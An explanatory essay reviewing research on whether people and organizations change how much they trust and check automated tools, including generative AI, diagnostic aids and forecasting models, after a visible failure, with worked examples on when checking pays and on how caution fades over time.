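# Do organizations recalibrate trust in automated tools after a visible failure?

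## What it means for an organization to recalibrate trust in a tool

Many organizations hand part of their work to automated tools. Lawyers draft court filings with generative AI, software that writes text on request. Hospitals use clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a patient. Trading firms let algorithms place orders, and lenders use statistical models to score credit applicants. All of these tools make errors, so someone has to decide how closely to check their output.

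An organization recalibrates when it changes how much it trusts a tool, and how closely it checks the tool's work, to better match the tool's real error rate and the harm its errors cause. If its checking already fits the tool, it has nothing to recalibrate. Most errors are known only in the office where they happen. A few become visible failures, which people outside the group that made or used the tool learn about because the error hurt someone, a judge wrote an order about it, researchers published a study, or a newspaper ran the story. Other organizations that use the tool, or a similar one, then learn something new about it.

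### Trust, reliance and verification

Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people use automated systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. Trust in a tool is the expectation that its output will be correct. People rely on a tool when they act on its output, whatever they believe about it. Verification practice, another behavior, is what people routinely do to check the tool, as distinct from what a policy tells them to do.

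Trust in a tool, reliance on it, and verification of its output can change independently. Suppose a lawyer uses a drafting tool that supplies case citations, and she looks up one in five. She then reads that the tool invented a case in someone else's brief. If she now doubts the tool but has a filing due that night, and so keeps using it and checking one citation in five, only her trust has changed. If her firm has a clerk look up every citation from then on, verification has risen, even if her opinion of the tool is the same. If the firm drops the tool to save money, reliance ends, though she may trust it as much as ever.

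Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. Operators sometimes lack the time to engage a system they trust, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also have to rely on a system they think poorly of, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust". The gap between trust and reliance is probably wider for organizations than for individuals, since Lee and See observe that trust matters less where fixed procedures govern the work. For example, a bank can require monthly tests of a model that all its staff trust.

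Trust that exceeds a tool's capabilities (overtrust) leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of them (distrust) leads to disuse, the rejection of a capable tool. Lee and See also describe functional specificity, which means that a person's trust tracks a system's separate functions and not only the system as a whole. This matters after a failure because a firm that learns its drafting tool invents cases has reason to check citations more carefully, but little reason to do the same for punctuation.

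### What can follow a visible failure

Trust may dip and then return, with people checking more for some weeks or months before drifting back to their old rate. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed a regular AI user who had received a citation to an article that did not exist and said the discovery "snapped me out of it". In their later experiment with programmers, the extra alertness after a visible failure seemed to fade within a task or two, though the numbers were small.

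Complacency is the usual name for the drift back to checking a usually reliable tool less. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, finds that it occurs under heavy load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The word implies blame, but whether blame is fair depends on how much checking the tool needed. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* first works out how often an operator in a flight simulation should look at the automated task, then calculates a penalty for what real participants did.

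A failure may lead to a lasting change in practice, such as a check that people still carry out years later, even if they never heard of the original error. Or it may lead to little more than a new policy. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes a survey respondent whose company requires a check of every AI response, but who then describes checking "the responses that seem suspect". This practice falls short of the policy and misses errors in responses that look fine.

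Finally, an organization can overreact by abandoning a tool worth keeping or checking it so heavily that the benefit disappears. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who undermined the potential gains from automated controllers by rejecting them. Lee and See do not trace the refusal to any particular failure, but disuse forfeits a tool's benefits whatever the cause.

### When a check pays

None of these outcomes is good or bad until one knows what the checking is worth. A check pays when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds its cost:

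*error rate × chance that the check catches the error × loss from an uncaught error > cost of the check*

Suppose a check takes $20 of someone's time and catches 90% of errors, and an error that gets through costs $5,000. If the tool errs in 1% of uses, each check saves 0.01 × 0.9 × $5,000 = $45 on average, more than it costs. If the tool errs in 0.1% of uses, each check saves only $4.50 on average, and the organization loses $15.50 per check. Checking breaks even at one error in 225 uses, or about 0.44%. An organization that stops checking once its tool's error rate falls below that level is acting sensibly, at least if its estimates are right.

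The 90% in the example is generous. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills work with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a defect that the supplied tests did not expose. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%. At that rate, the check in the example saves $19.72 when the error rate is 1%, slightly less than it costs. Asking the checkers how well they had done would not help much either, because in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

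The catch rate also tends to fall as the error rate falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) draws on research showing that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, and argues that verification can become more expensive when a system is very accurate. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets better. If the tool in the example improves to a 0.1% error rate and the checker's catch rate slips to 50%, the value of a check falls from $45 to $2.50, a larger drop than the improvement alone would cause.

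An organization can also make the tool's output cheaper to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that whether a tool is worth deploying in a regulated firm depends more on the cost of checking than on how often the tool errs. Pulling a field out of a document is slow but confirming it is quick, whereas a judgment call takes nearly as much work to review as to make. If a firm cuts the cost of a check from $20 to $4, for example by having software confirm that each cited passage exists, the check is worth paying for even at a 0.1% error rate. A failure that prompts this kind of redesign could permanently change how the firm works without making anyone trust the tool less.

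A worker may check a tool's output less than the organization would like because the worker bears less of the loss from a failure. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses whether to delegate a task to AI and how hard to check the result. Their expression for the gain from checking has the same form as the rule above, but it also subtracts the effort of redoing the work after the worker finds an error and allows for the chance that the worker's own version is wrong too. The worker weighs that gain by their own stakes. In the paper's illustrative numbers, a failure means a loss of 12 units for the institution and 6 for the worker. In the dollar example, an employee who expects to bear $1,000 of the $5,000 loss sees a $9 benefit from a $20 effort and skips the check, even though the firm would have wanted it and the employee is neither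 lazy nor mistaken about the tool. Huang and colleagues also find that behavior changes abruptly at thresholds, so a small difference in a worker's ability to verify can separate careful delegation from delegation with no checking.

### How far one failure should move a belief

The error rate in the formula is somebody's estimate, and how far a failure should shift it depends on how much experience stands behind it. A simple way to do the sum is to treat the existing belief as a stock of past uses, add the new errors to the old ones, and divide by all the uses together. (Statisticians will recognize a beta prior.)

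Suppose two users each have an estimate of a tool's error rate that carries as much weight as 1,000 past uses. The first expects errors 0.01% of the time, or 0.1 errors in 1,000 uses. The second expects 1%, or 10 errors. Both then see one error in 100 further uses. The first user's estimate rises to 1.1 errors in 1,100 uses, or 0.1%, ten times what it was. The second user's becomes 11 in 1,100, which is still 1%. A newcomer who also expects 0.01%, but whose estimate carries the weight of only 100 uses, would move to 1.01 errors in 200 after seeing the same error, or about 0.5%, roughly 50 times the starting estimate.

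| User | Estimate before | Estimate after one error in 100 uses | Average saving from a $20 check, before | Average saving, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist, 1,000 past uses | 0.01% | 0.1% | $0.45 | $4.50 |
| Skeptic, 1,000 past uses | 1% | 1% | $45 | $45 |
| Newcomer, 100 past uses | 0.01% | 0.5% | $0.45 | $22.73 |

The skeptic was already checking and should continue. The optimist's estimate of the error rate has risen, but checking still isn't worthwhile unless an uncaught error would cost more than about $22,000. If the tool then runs cleanly, the optimist's estimate returns to 0.01% after 9,900 further uses, or about five months in an office that uses the tool 100 times a day. A brief dip in trust can therefore be rational, even if from outside the organization seems to have taken fright and then forgotten. Only the newcomer should start checking, and 28 clean uses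 are enough to bring that estimate back below the break-even point.

Real cases are more complicated, and some of the complications are reasons for more checking than the table suggests. Clean uses count as evidence only if someone would have noticed an error. An office that has stopped looking will record a long run of apparent successes however the tool performs, so those successes don't justify its growing confidence. People who hear about a failure at another organization usually don't learn how often the tool was used without one. A lawyer who reads about one invented case, for example, does not learn how many thousands of filings contained none. A failure may also reveal a kind of error that no one had thought possible, in which case the 1,000 past uses were never much of a test for it.

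People also react to factors the sum doesn't include, such as when an error occurs. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) found that trust ratings were lowest when a single severe error came last in a series of 14 images, although an error on the first image is equally strong evidence about the classifier.

### What would count as evidence of lasting change

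A study of whether a failure had a lasting effect on checking should measure how often staff verify the tool's output before the failure, soon after it, and again some years later, when some of the staff who remember it have left. Each measurement should divide the number of checks by the number of times the tool was used. If a hospital reviewed 200 alerts last year and 400 this year, but the number of alerts tripled, it reviewed a smaller share of them. The study should also record the tool's error rate, which is needed to judge whether a decline in checking is justified or dangerous.

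Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, come close to this standard for a different question. They followed 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Written comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 0.79 in the last. General leniency doesn't explain the change, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months. Yu and colleagues lean toward habituation, but they did not measure whether the agents' code was improving, and they concede that if it was, the reviewers may have been right to relax. Without that measure, I would not lean far toward either explanation.

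Error rates are hard to measure when errors are rare. To say with 95% confidence that a tool's error rate is below 0.1%, an organization needs to test about 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors. For a rate below 0.01%, it needs about 30,000. *The Verification Tax* (2026) derives a requirement that grows faster for a related task, testing whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For that test to stay meaningful as errors become rarer, the number of cases must grow at least with the inverse square of the error rate, so a tool with a tenth of the errors needs on the order of a hundred times as many cases.

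Records this good rarely exist, and most discussion of whether organizations learn from failures relies on substitutes. Incident counts are the most tempting substitute, but they can rise while the incident rate falls. If a tool has ten incidents in 10,000 uses and then twenty in 100,000, the count doubles but the rate falls by 80%. Counts also rise when people start looking for a problem or reporting it, and fall when a vendor fixes the tool, even if no one changes how they check the tool's work. A written policy is evidence that someone in authority reacted, but not of what people do when they are busy, as the respondent with the suspect-answers habit illustrates.

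Survey results on how often people check AI output vary widely. Of 890 usable answers that Kelley and colleagues collected in the United States in May 2025, 75% described checking generative AI output at least sometimes, and only 13% said "always". *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports an EY survey in which fewer than one user in three verified AI content, and a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted output without checking it. Differences in wording and population must explain much of this variation. Asking the same people repeatedly may be more informative than a single poll. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they had spent longer than usual, but those who generally rated themselves highly were not reliably more thorough than those who gave themselves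 low ratings.

Observed behavior can look different again. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025, two months before the survey by Kelley and colleagues. Users clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. That is far below the survey's 75%, even though the people and tasks were different, many of the searches surely didn't merit a check, and someone can verify an answer without clicking the links in the summary.

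## How individual users respond to seeing a tool fail

In laboratory experiments, researchers can decide when a tool fails, make sure the user notices, and record what the user checks afterwards. In most of these experiments, trust fell after a failure, but what people did next varied. In some, participants abandoned a tool that outperformed them. In another, about three-quarters followed a tool's wrong diagnosis soon after the tool had missed a fault.

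### Early experiments

In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), people ran a simulated pasteurization plant using either automatic or manual control. Even a brief fault affected their trust over several trials. Whether they used the automatic controllers depended on both their trust in them and their confidence in their own manual skill. A model based on those two ratings and individual biases accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use. Operators also looked more often at controllers they distrusted, and *Trust in automation. Part II* found the same inverse relationship between trust and monitoring in another process-control simulation.

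An operator who loses trust in a tool can take over the work or keep using the tool and watch it more closely. Operators in Lee's plant could do either, but some later experiments allowed only one, which makes their results hard to compare.

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to judge whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they learned why it might err. Learning this raised both their trust and their reliance, even when the aid didn't deserve trust. If the same holds outside the laboratory, a vendor may be able to regain users' trust by explaining a failure well, without fixing it.

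### Abandoning a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In the first, 361 participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well real MBA students had done relative to their classmates. In 15 practice rounds, one group saw the model's forecasts, a second made their own, and a third did both, and all three saw the true results. A fourth group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

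Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for relying on their own forecasts. Participants who had watched the model perform were still less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat them. Two further studies, with 410 and 1,036 online participants, used the task of ranking US states by airline passengers, on which human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. Watching the model again made participants less likely to choose it, although in the smaller study the effect was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model win.

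In their work on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In their first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among those who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that was not statistically significant.

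Some of the lost confidence was deserved. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while people who had watched the model expected about 15. The true number was six. But watching the model also led people to overestimate its typical error by more. Its rankings were off by about 4.4 places on average. People who had seen neither forecaster guessed 5.1, and those who had seen both guessed 6.5. The choice people made after watching the model cost them money.

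The participants also could not check a forecast before relying on it. They had to use the model for every paid round or for none, so the studies measure reliance but not verification.

### Training people on a tool's failures

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology measured how people verified an automated aid's diagnoses. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which valves occasionally leaked or sensors broke. The aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking to open tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each visible for ten seconds. Meanwhile, they had to record a reading every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at unpredictable times. The computer logged every click, so the researchers could compare what participants looked at with what they needed to see to check the diagnosis.

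*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reported results from 23 engineering students who used a diagnostic aid. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during an hour of practice. Every 20 minutes, the experimenter went over these students' own fault records with them to make sure they noticed the misses. The other students practiced with an aid that made no errors. Everyone then worked through 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, misdiagnosed the fourteenth, and handled the other eleven correctly.

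The students who had seen failures checked the aid more closely when it was silent, making 19.1 information requests a minute against 14.4 for those who had only been warned. When the aid missed its first fault in the working session, 18.2% of them failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of the warning-only group. Without an unwarned group, the experiment can't show whether the warning had any effect, but it was clearly not enough. By the second missed fault, the rates were almost equal, at 18.2% and 22.2%. The warning-only students seem to have learned from one failure on the job roughly what the others had learned in training, though these percentages come from only about a dozen people in each group.

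None of this carried over to the aid's diagnoses. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with little difference between the groups, even though most had just noticed the aid miss a fault. The students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had been more thorough from the start. During the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly, they inspected 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for the students who later followed the wrong diagnosis.

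An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarize, used wrong diagnoses as the training failures instead. Trainees who had seen them later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been warned, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. In both experiments, people did more of the kind of checking that would have caught the failure they had seen. A narrow response is sensible when only one function is unreliable, but in the 2008 experiment both functions were, and the students had seen only one of them fail in training.

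### How long the extra checking lasts

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used a similar setup to test whether the effect of a failure wears off. The participants were 88 engineering students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either five correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, and then another wrong one.

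Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, and even then it stayed below that of students who had seen no failure. Over the two hours, students who had seen the early failure called up 97.4% of the readings they needed to check the diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and neither group's rate declined significantly. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure has a more lasting effect on behavior than on trust. When the tool gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of the students who had seen the early failure followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others.

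Those two percentages pool the short and long sessions, and the separate counts are less encouraging.

| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the short sessions. After two hours, the two groups differed by one person. With 22 students in each cell, this could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the protection faded, but it is also weak evidence that the protection lasted.

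Users can also keep checking readings without taking them in. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had called up every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". An organization that counted completed checks would have recorded that all five students fully verified the diagnosis.

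*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which appeared the same year, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from following an aid's wrong advice or overlooking problems it fails to flag. The Berlin results are compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", because seeing a failure made these errors less common for a while, at least when the next failure was of the same kind.

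### Errors by AI classifiers

More recent studies of AI systems often measure only self-reported trust. Freel and colleagues had 364 people watch an AI system classify 14 images, either as a military operator looking for security risks or as a moderator protecting children on social media. The system made at most one error, which was always to flag something harmless, and participants rated their trust in it once, at the end. When the error came last, average trust was 2.72 out of 5 if the error was severe and 3.35 if it was mild. One participant wrote that the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

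Freel and colleagues suggest that recent events weigh more heavily in people's judgment and that a late error leaves no time for trust to recover. The second explanation may be enough on its own. Participants who saw the error on the first image then saw 13 correct classifications before giving a rating, and in the Berlin experiment trust recovered over a run of correct outputs not much longer than that. Having participants rate their trust after every image would help separate the two explanations. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no error, the combined effect of timing and severity was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

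The drop in trust after a late, severe error was clear only in the military setting, and the authors infer that people are more forgiving in social media moderation. That may be right, but each condition had only about 23 people, and trust also fell in the social media setting, by 0.55 points compared with 0.85 in the military one. Many participants wrote that they would want a human to review the classifier's output, but the experiment gave them no opportunity to act on this, so it can't show whether they would have.

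In the study of programmers by Dissanayake and colleagues, which did examine behavior, the extra alertness seemed to fade within a task or two. The Berlin students, however, kept up their clicking for two hours. One possible reason is that the students were told to call up the same short set of readings every time, while a programmer reviewing code has to decide each time what to look at and when to stop.

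### Why checking falls again

Reichenbach and colleagues describe two feedback loops. In the first, each time the aid gives correct advice, the user trusts it a little more and puts less effort into checking. If nothing bad follows, the saved effort acts as a reward and the user checks even less. In the second, a failure lowers the user's trust and leads them to check more. When a tool is usually right, the first loop runs much more often than the second.

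The second loop also depends on someone noticing the failure. An error the user misses seems like a correct answer, so it strengthens the habit it should have interrupted. The Berlin researchers had to build feedback into their training for this reason. Outside a laboratory, a missed error may be found weeks later in another department, or never.

This can mislead even a careful person. Suppose a tool errs in 1% of uses, a check catches 90% of errors, and the user never learns of uncaught errors. Someone who checks every output notices nine errors in 1,000 uses. Someone who checks one output in five notices an average of 1.8, and if that person counts every other use as a success, the tool appears to err only 0.18% of the time. At the prices used earlier, $20 for a check and $5,000 for an uncaught error, checking saves money when the error rate is above about 0.44%. This user therefore concludes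 that checking wastes money and checks less, although each $20 check still prevents $45 in losses on average. In this example, the apparent error rate drops below the break-even point once the user checks fewer than about half of the outputs.

The remedy is to divide the number of errors found by the number of outputs checked. Here that is 1.8 divided by 200, or 0.9%. This works only if the user picks outputs at random rather than checking the ones that look suspicious.

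### Why people reject some tools and keep following others

The forecasters in the algorithm aversion studies gave up a good tool after seeing it make mistakes, while most of the students in the 2008 Berlin experiment followed a bad diagnosis from a tool they knew could be wrong. Differences between the experiments probably explain much of the contrast.

The errors differed between the studies. In the MBA task, the model's forecasts missed by about 23 percentiles on average, and participants saw 15 of them in a row, which is closer to watching a mediocre performance than to seeing a single failure. The Berlin aid was right nearly every time, so a failure stood out.

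The forecasters and the Berlin students also faced different choices. The forecasters had to hand over all ten paid predictions or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, so some of the forecasters' refusals may have been objections to giving up control. The Berlin students kept control throughout. The aid stayed on, and they decided case by case whether to accept its proposals, which made accepting them the easy option.

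Doing without the tool also added very little work for the forecasters, who had to make their own predictions anyway and had no other tasks. A Berlin student who set the diagnosis aside had to work out the fault alone while handling side tasks, and complacency develops when tasks compete for attention.

Users' self-confidence also matters, as it did in Lee's plant. In one of the 2015 studies, participants whose pay depended on an easier target were more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model, although their confidence in the model was no different. *The dynamics of trust* compared automation with human partners in two process-control experiments and found that trust was more strongly related to how people divided the work when the partner was automated. The same loss of trust may therefore lead people to take more work away from a machine than from a colleague.

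If this account is right, confident users who have time and an easy alternative will tend to drop a tool after seeing it fail, while busy users who would struggle without it will keep it and perhaps check it more closely for a while. This is still a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied all of the conditions together.

### What the experiments leave open about organizations

Most of the laboratory participants were students, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency in experts as well as novices, so the short length of the sessions is a bigger limitation. The longest session described here lasted about two hours, and a failure that changes behavior for an afternoon may have no effect a year later. Yu and colleagues followed code reviewers for months, but they studied gradual habituation and did not compare checking before and after a particular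 failure. The planted failures were also frequent. The tools failed on two in ten faults or one in 20 diagnoses, which gives people far more reminders that a tool can err than one error in 1,000 uses would.

The experiments also studied people who saw the failure themselves, whereas most staff in an organization hear about a failure from a colleague, a memo or a newspaper. The closest laboratory equivalent is the group that Bahner and colleagues only warned that the tool might fail, 80% of whom overlooked the first fault the tool missed. The comparison is loose, because a warning is weaker than news of an actual failure, and news of a colleague's public embarrassment may be stronger than either.

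Unlike a study participant, an organization can also make a check compulsory, have a second person do it, punish people who skip it, or replace the tool. A strict rule might keep staff checking often even if they trust the tool completely, but many of those checks might miss errors. The person who saw the failure may have no say over how much time anyone gets for checking, or may leave and be replaced by someone who has only seen the tool succeed.

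## How organizations learn from serious errors and later forget

An employee misled by a tool can start checking it more closely the same day, but colleagues who weren't there will do so only if the organization gives them a reason and the time. Suppose a bookkeeper finds that her company's invoice-reading software sometimes drops a digit. She tells her manager, who sets aside an hour a week for comparing invoices with the ledger, writes down who does it and how they pick the invoices, and has new staff practice on the ones the software misread. Someone who joins two years later will make the same comparison without having heard of the dropped digits.

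These changes may not last. The manager may leave, his successor may want the hour for something else, or a reorganization may put the bookkeepers in a team with its own procedures. The written routine could remain when no one has time to follow it. Turnover alone can remove most of the people who remember the error. If a fifth of the staff leave every year, and these people are as likely to go as anyone else, only about a third of them remain after five years.

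In a literature review discussed in Stockholm School of Economics' *How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure?* (2020), Kristina Dahlin and colleagues identify opportunity, motivation and ability as the mechanisms of such learning. They also describe spurious successes, in which a faulty process still produces a good outcome. An example would be a week in which nobody compared the invoices and none happened to be wrong.

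The attention an error gets depends heavily on the harm it does. Keith, Horvath and Klamar (2020), in *The more severe the merrier*, had 216 students and 121 employees read about everyday mistakes and varied the severity of the consequences. Both groups rated errors with severe consequences as more useful to learn from, and the employees also remembered them better. Other researchers argue that organizations learn most from moderate failures, because severe ones make people defensive. Keith and colleagues describe the evidence on this as mixed. If severity does drive attention, a company will learn less from a misread invoice that a clerk catches than from one that it pays, even though the software made the same error.

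### Drug companies after serious errors

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, ask why organizations that have become more careful later become less careful again. They developed their theory from NASA's loss of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. They argue that a serious error shifts an organization's focus toward safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency or innovation. As the error's effect on safety weakens, the organization returns to those other aims, and the activities that come with them lead to further errors.

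The researchers tested the theory on all 146 pharmaceutical firms that introduced drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States from 1997 to 2004, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. In that period, 48 of the firms had a serious error, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to win FDA approval for a new one, or having to add a boxed warning to a label. The researchers measured a firm's focus on safety by its drug testing and its scientific articles connected to new clinical trials, and its focus on innovation by its patent applications.

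After a serious error, testing and articles increased and patent applications fell significantly. Both effects then diminished.

Polidoro and his colleagues call this oscillation because firms swing between goals that compete for attention. In their account, a firm can become less careful even if it still knows everything it learned from the error, and the next serious error can make it careful again. Polidoro told UT Austin News that no data point in the sample supported the idea that a firm can be equally good at two competing goals. He and his colleagues list staff turnover, reorganization, new executives, investor pressure and long periods without serious errors among the causes of forgetting. In *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, Polidoro adds that the press and public move on, while early success in preventing a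 repeat creates a false sense of security. Outside bodies can also renew a firm's attention to a risk, for example through supervisory reviews.

These measures track effort, and more effort doesn't necessarily make drugs safer. A firm that fails to win approval may also have to run more trials if it still wants to sell the drug, and it can stop once it has its answer. A later decline in testing could therefore reflect either complacency or completed trials. Eight years is also a short time to observe a firm's full cycle, given that NASA's two accidents were 17 years apart. The study is probably better evidence that the response to an error fades than that the fading causes the next error.

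Polidoro advises that a period without serious errors "is not justification for weakening focus on safety". This advice seems too strong for a company whose own tests show its tool's error rate has fallen, but it fits one that has merely stopped hearing about errors.

### Rocket launches

Madsen and Desai (2010) found in *Failing to Learn?* that lessons from failure lasted much longer than lessons from success. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, their data covered more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After one year, they retained an estimated 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% of what they had learned from a success. If those rates held steady, organizations would take about six years to lose half of what they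 had learned from a failure, but less than eight months to lose half of what they had learned from a success.

The article illustrates the difference with two shuttle flights. Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during a 2002 launch but completed its mission, and NASA investigated only minimally. After foam loss destroyed Columbia the next year, investigators conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

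Madsen and Desai measure outcomes by whether a launch failed. That is closer to what matters than a count of articles, and a lost rocket is hard to overlook. But we can't tell from this measure why launches improved. Engineers may have inspected more carefully, or they may have redesigned a part so that it needed less inspection.

A standard statistical method in this field can also show learning where none exists, according to Bennett and Snyder (2017) in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*. They list Madsen and Desai among those who use it. The method predicts each outcome from the running totals of past successes and past failures. Suppose every attempt has a 1% chance of failing, whatever happened before. If the attempts are grouped by how many failures preceded them, each group is a string of successes that ends in a failure, because the failure moves the next attempt into a new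 group. The last group is the exception, since it may have no failure. Within a group, the failure always comes when the total of past successes is highest. The results therefore make it look as if successes make failure more likely and each failure makes the next attempt safer. Running totals also distort the usual significance tests, so chance results pass them far too often.

Bennett and Snyder then tried the method on records of American liver transplants, counting a death within a day as a failure. The method gave strong evidence that centers learned from failure. But when they replaced the real deaths with random ones, the apparent learning was twice as large.

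Their preferred method tests whether recent failures predict the next outcome. In 111,719 transplants from 1989 to 2011, about 1.1% of patients died within a day. After such a death, the next patient at the same center was 0.74 percentage points more likely to die within a day, the opposite of what learning would produce. Deaths two to ten transplants earlier generally made no difference to that risk.

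This test would miss a lesson that took a year to become a new procedure, because transplants at the same center were about nine days apart on average and ten of them span roughly three months. Some patients may also have died without anyone making a mistake, which would leave less to learn. Bennett and Snyder do not claim to have refuted the earlier studies, which vary the method in ways that may reduce the problem, and they did not reanalyze the launch data. But the error they describe would make organizations appear to learn more from failure than from success, which is what Madsen and Desai found, so the 89% needs confirmation by another method.

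If the launch result holds up, it is still compatible with the drug companies' fading response. A redesigned rocket part keeps working after people stop thinking about the accident, whereas extra testing continues only as long as someone pays for it. An organization can therefore keep the specific lesson of an accident but lose the general caution, as NASA may have done. It redesigned the leaking booster joint that destroyed Challenger, but later lost Columbia to foam. For users of automated tools, this suggests that a failure will have a longer effect if it leads to a change in the software or workflow rather than a reminder to be careful.

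### Blaming the user

Focusing on one kind of failure can lead an organization to neglect others. Park, Lehman and Ramanujam (2023), in *Driven to Distraction*, studied accident reports that natural gas pipeline operators filed with the US pipeline safety regulator from 2002 to 2012. Failures that operators attributed to human error were associated with fewer human-error failures afterwards, but also with more failures from other causes. Operators learned less from failures with other causes.

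Park and colleagues attribute this to limited attention, since a human error attracts so much of it that less remains for other risks. Their text analysis of the reports, their simulations and a supplementary study are consistent with this explanation.

The study sorts accidents by cause, so it can detect a trade-off that a total would hide. The sorting is also the study's weak point, because the reports came from the operators. An operator that had just admitted to a human error might have preferred to attribute the next accident to equipment, which could produce some of the pattern even if the actual causes had not changed.

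The finding matters for automated tools because when one fails, there is almost always a person to blame for using its output without catching the error. A law firm can blame one lawyer for an invented case, and the company in the earlier example can blame the bookkeeper who entered the wrong amount.

Suppose the company has 200 bookkeepers, each of whom puts 50 invoices a month through software that misreads 1% of them, for a total of 100 misread invoices a month. Dismissing the bookkeeper whose mistake became public prevents an average of one misreading every two months, or none if the company hires a replacement. Retraining everyone to compare amounts should catch more dropped digits, which is the benefit Park and colleagues found. But if retraining takes time away from the people who test the software after each update, a new kind of misreading may go unnoticed for longer. The students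 in the Berlin experiments similarly checked more closely only for the kind of failure they had already seen.

Blame can also hide the evidence an organization needs to decide how closely to check its tools. Bennett and Snyder quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asks executives what share of their organizations' failures are truly blameworthy. They usually answer 2% to 5%, but say that 70% to 90% are treated as blameworthy. Many failures therefore go unreported, she writes. If bookkeepers quietly correct invoices that software misread because they fear getting in trouble, the software will look more accurate than it is. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai warns that managers may respond to failure by firing people instead of learning from it. The person they fire may also be the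 one who knows most about how the tool went wrong.

Sometimes the problem is the user. If one bookkeeper never compares the amounts and the other 199 compare every one, supervising that bookkeeper is the cheapest remedy. The company can check whether the problem is limited to one person by giving several bookkeepers the same misread invoice and counting how many catch the error.

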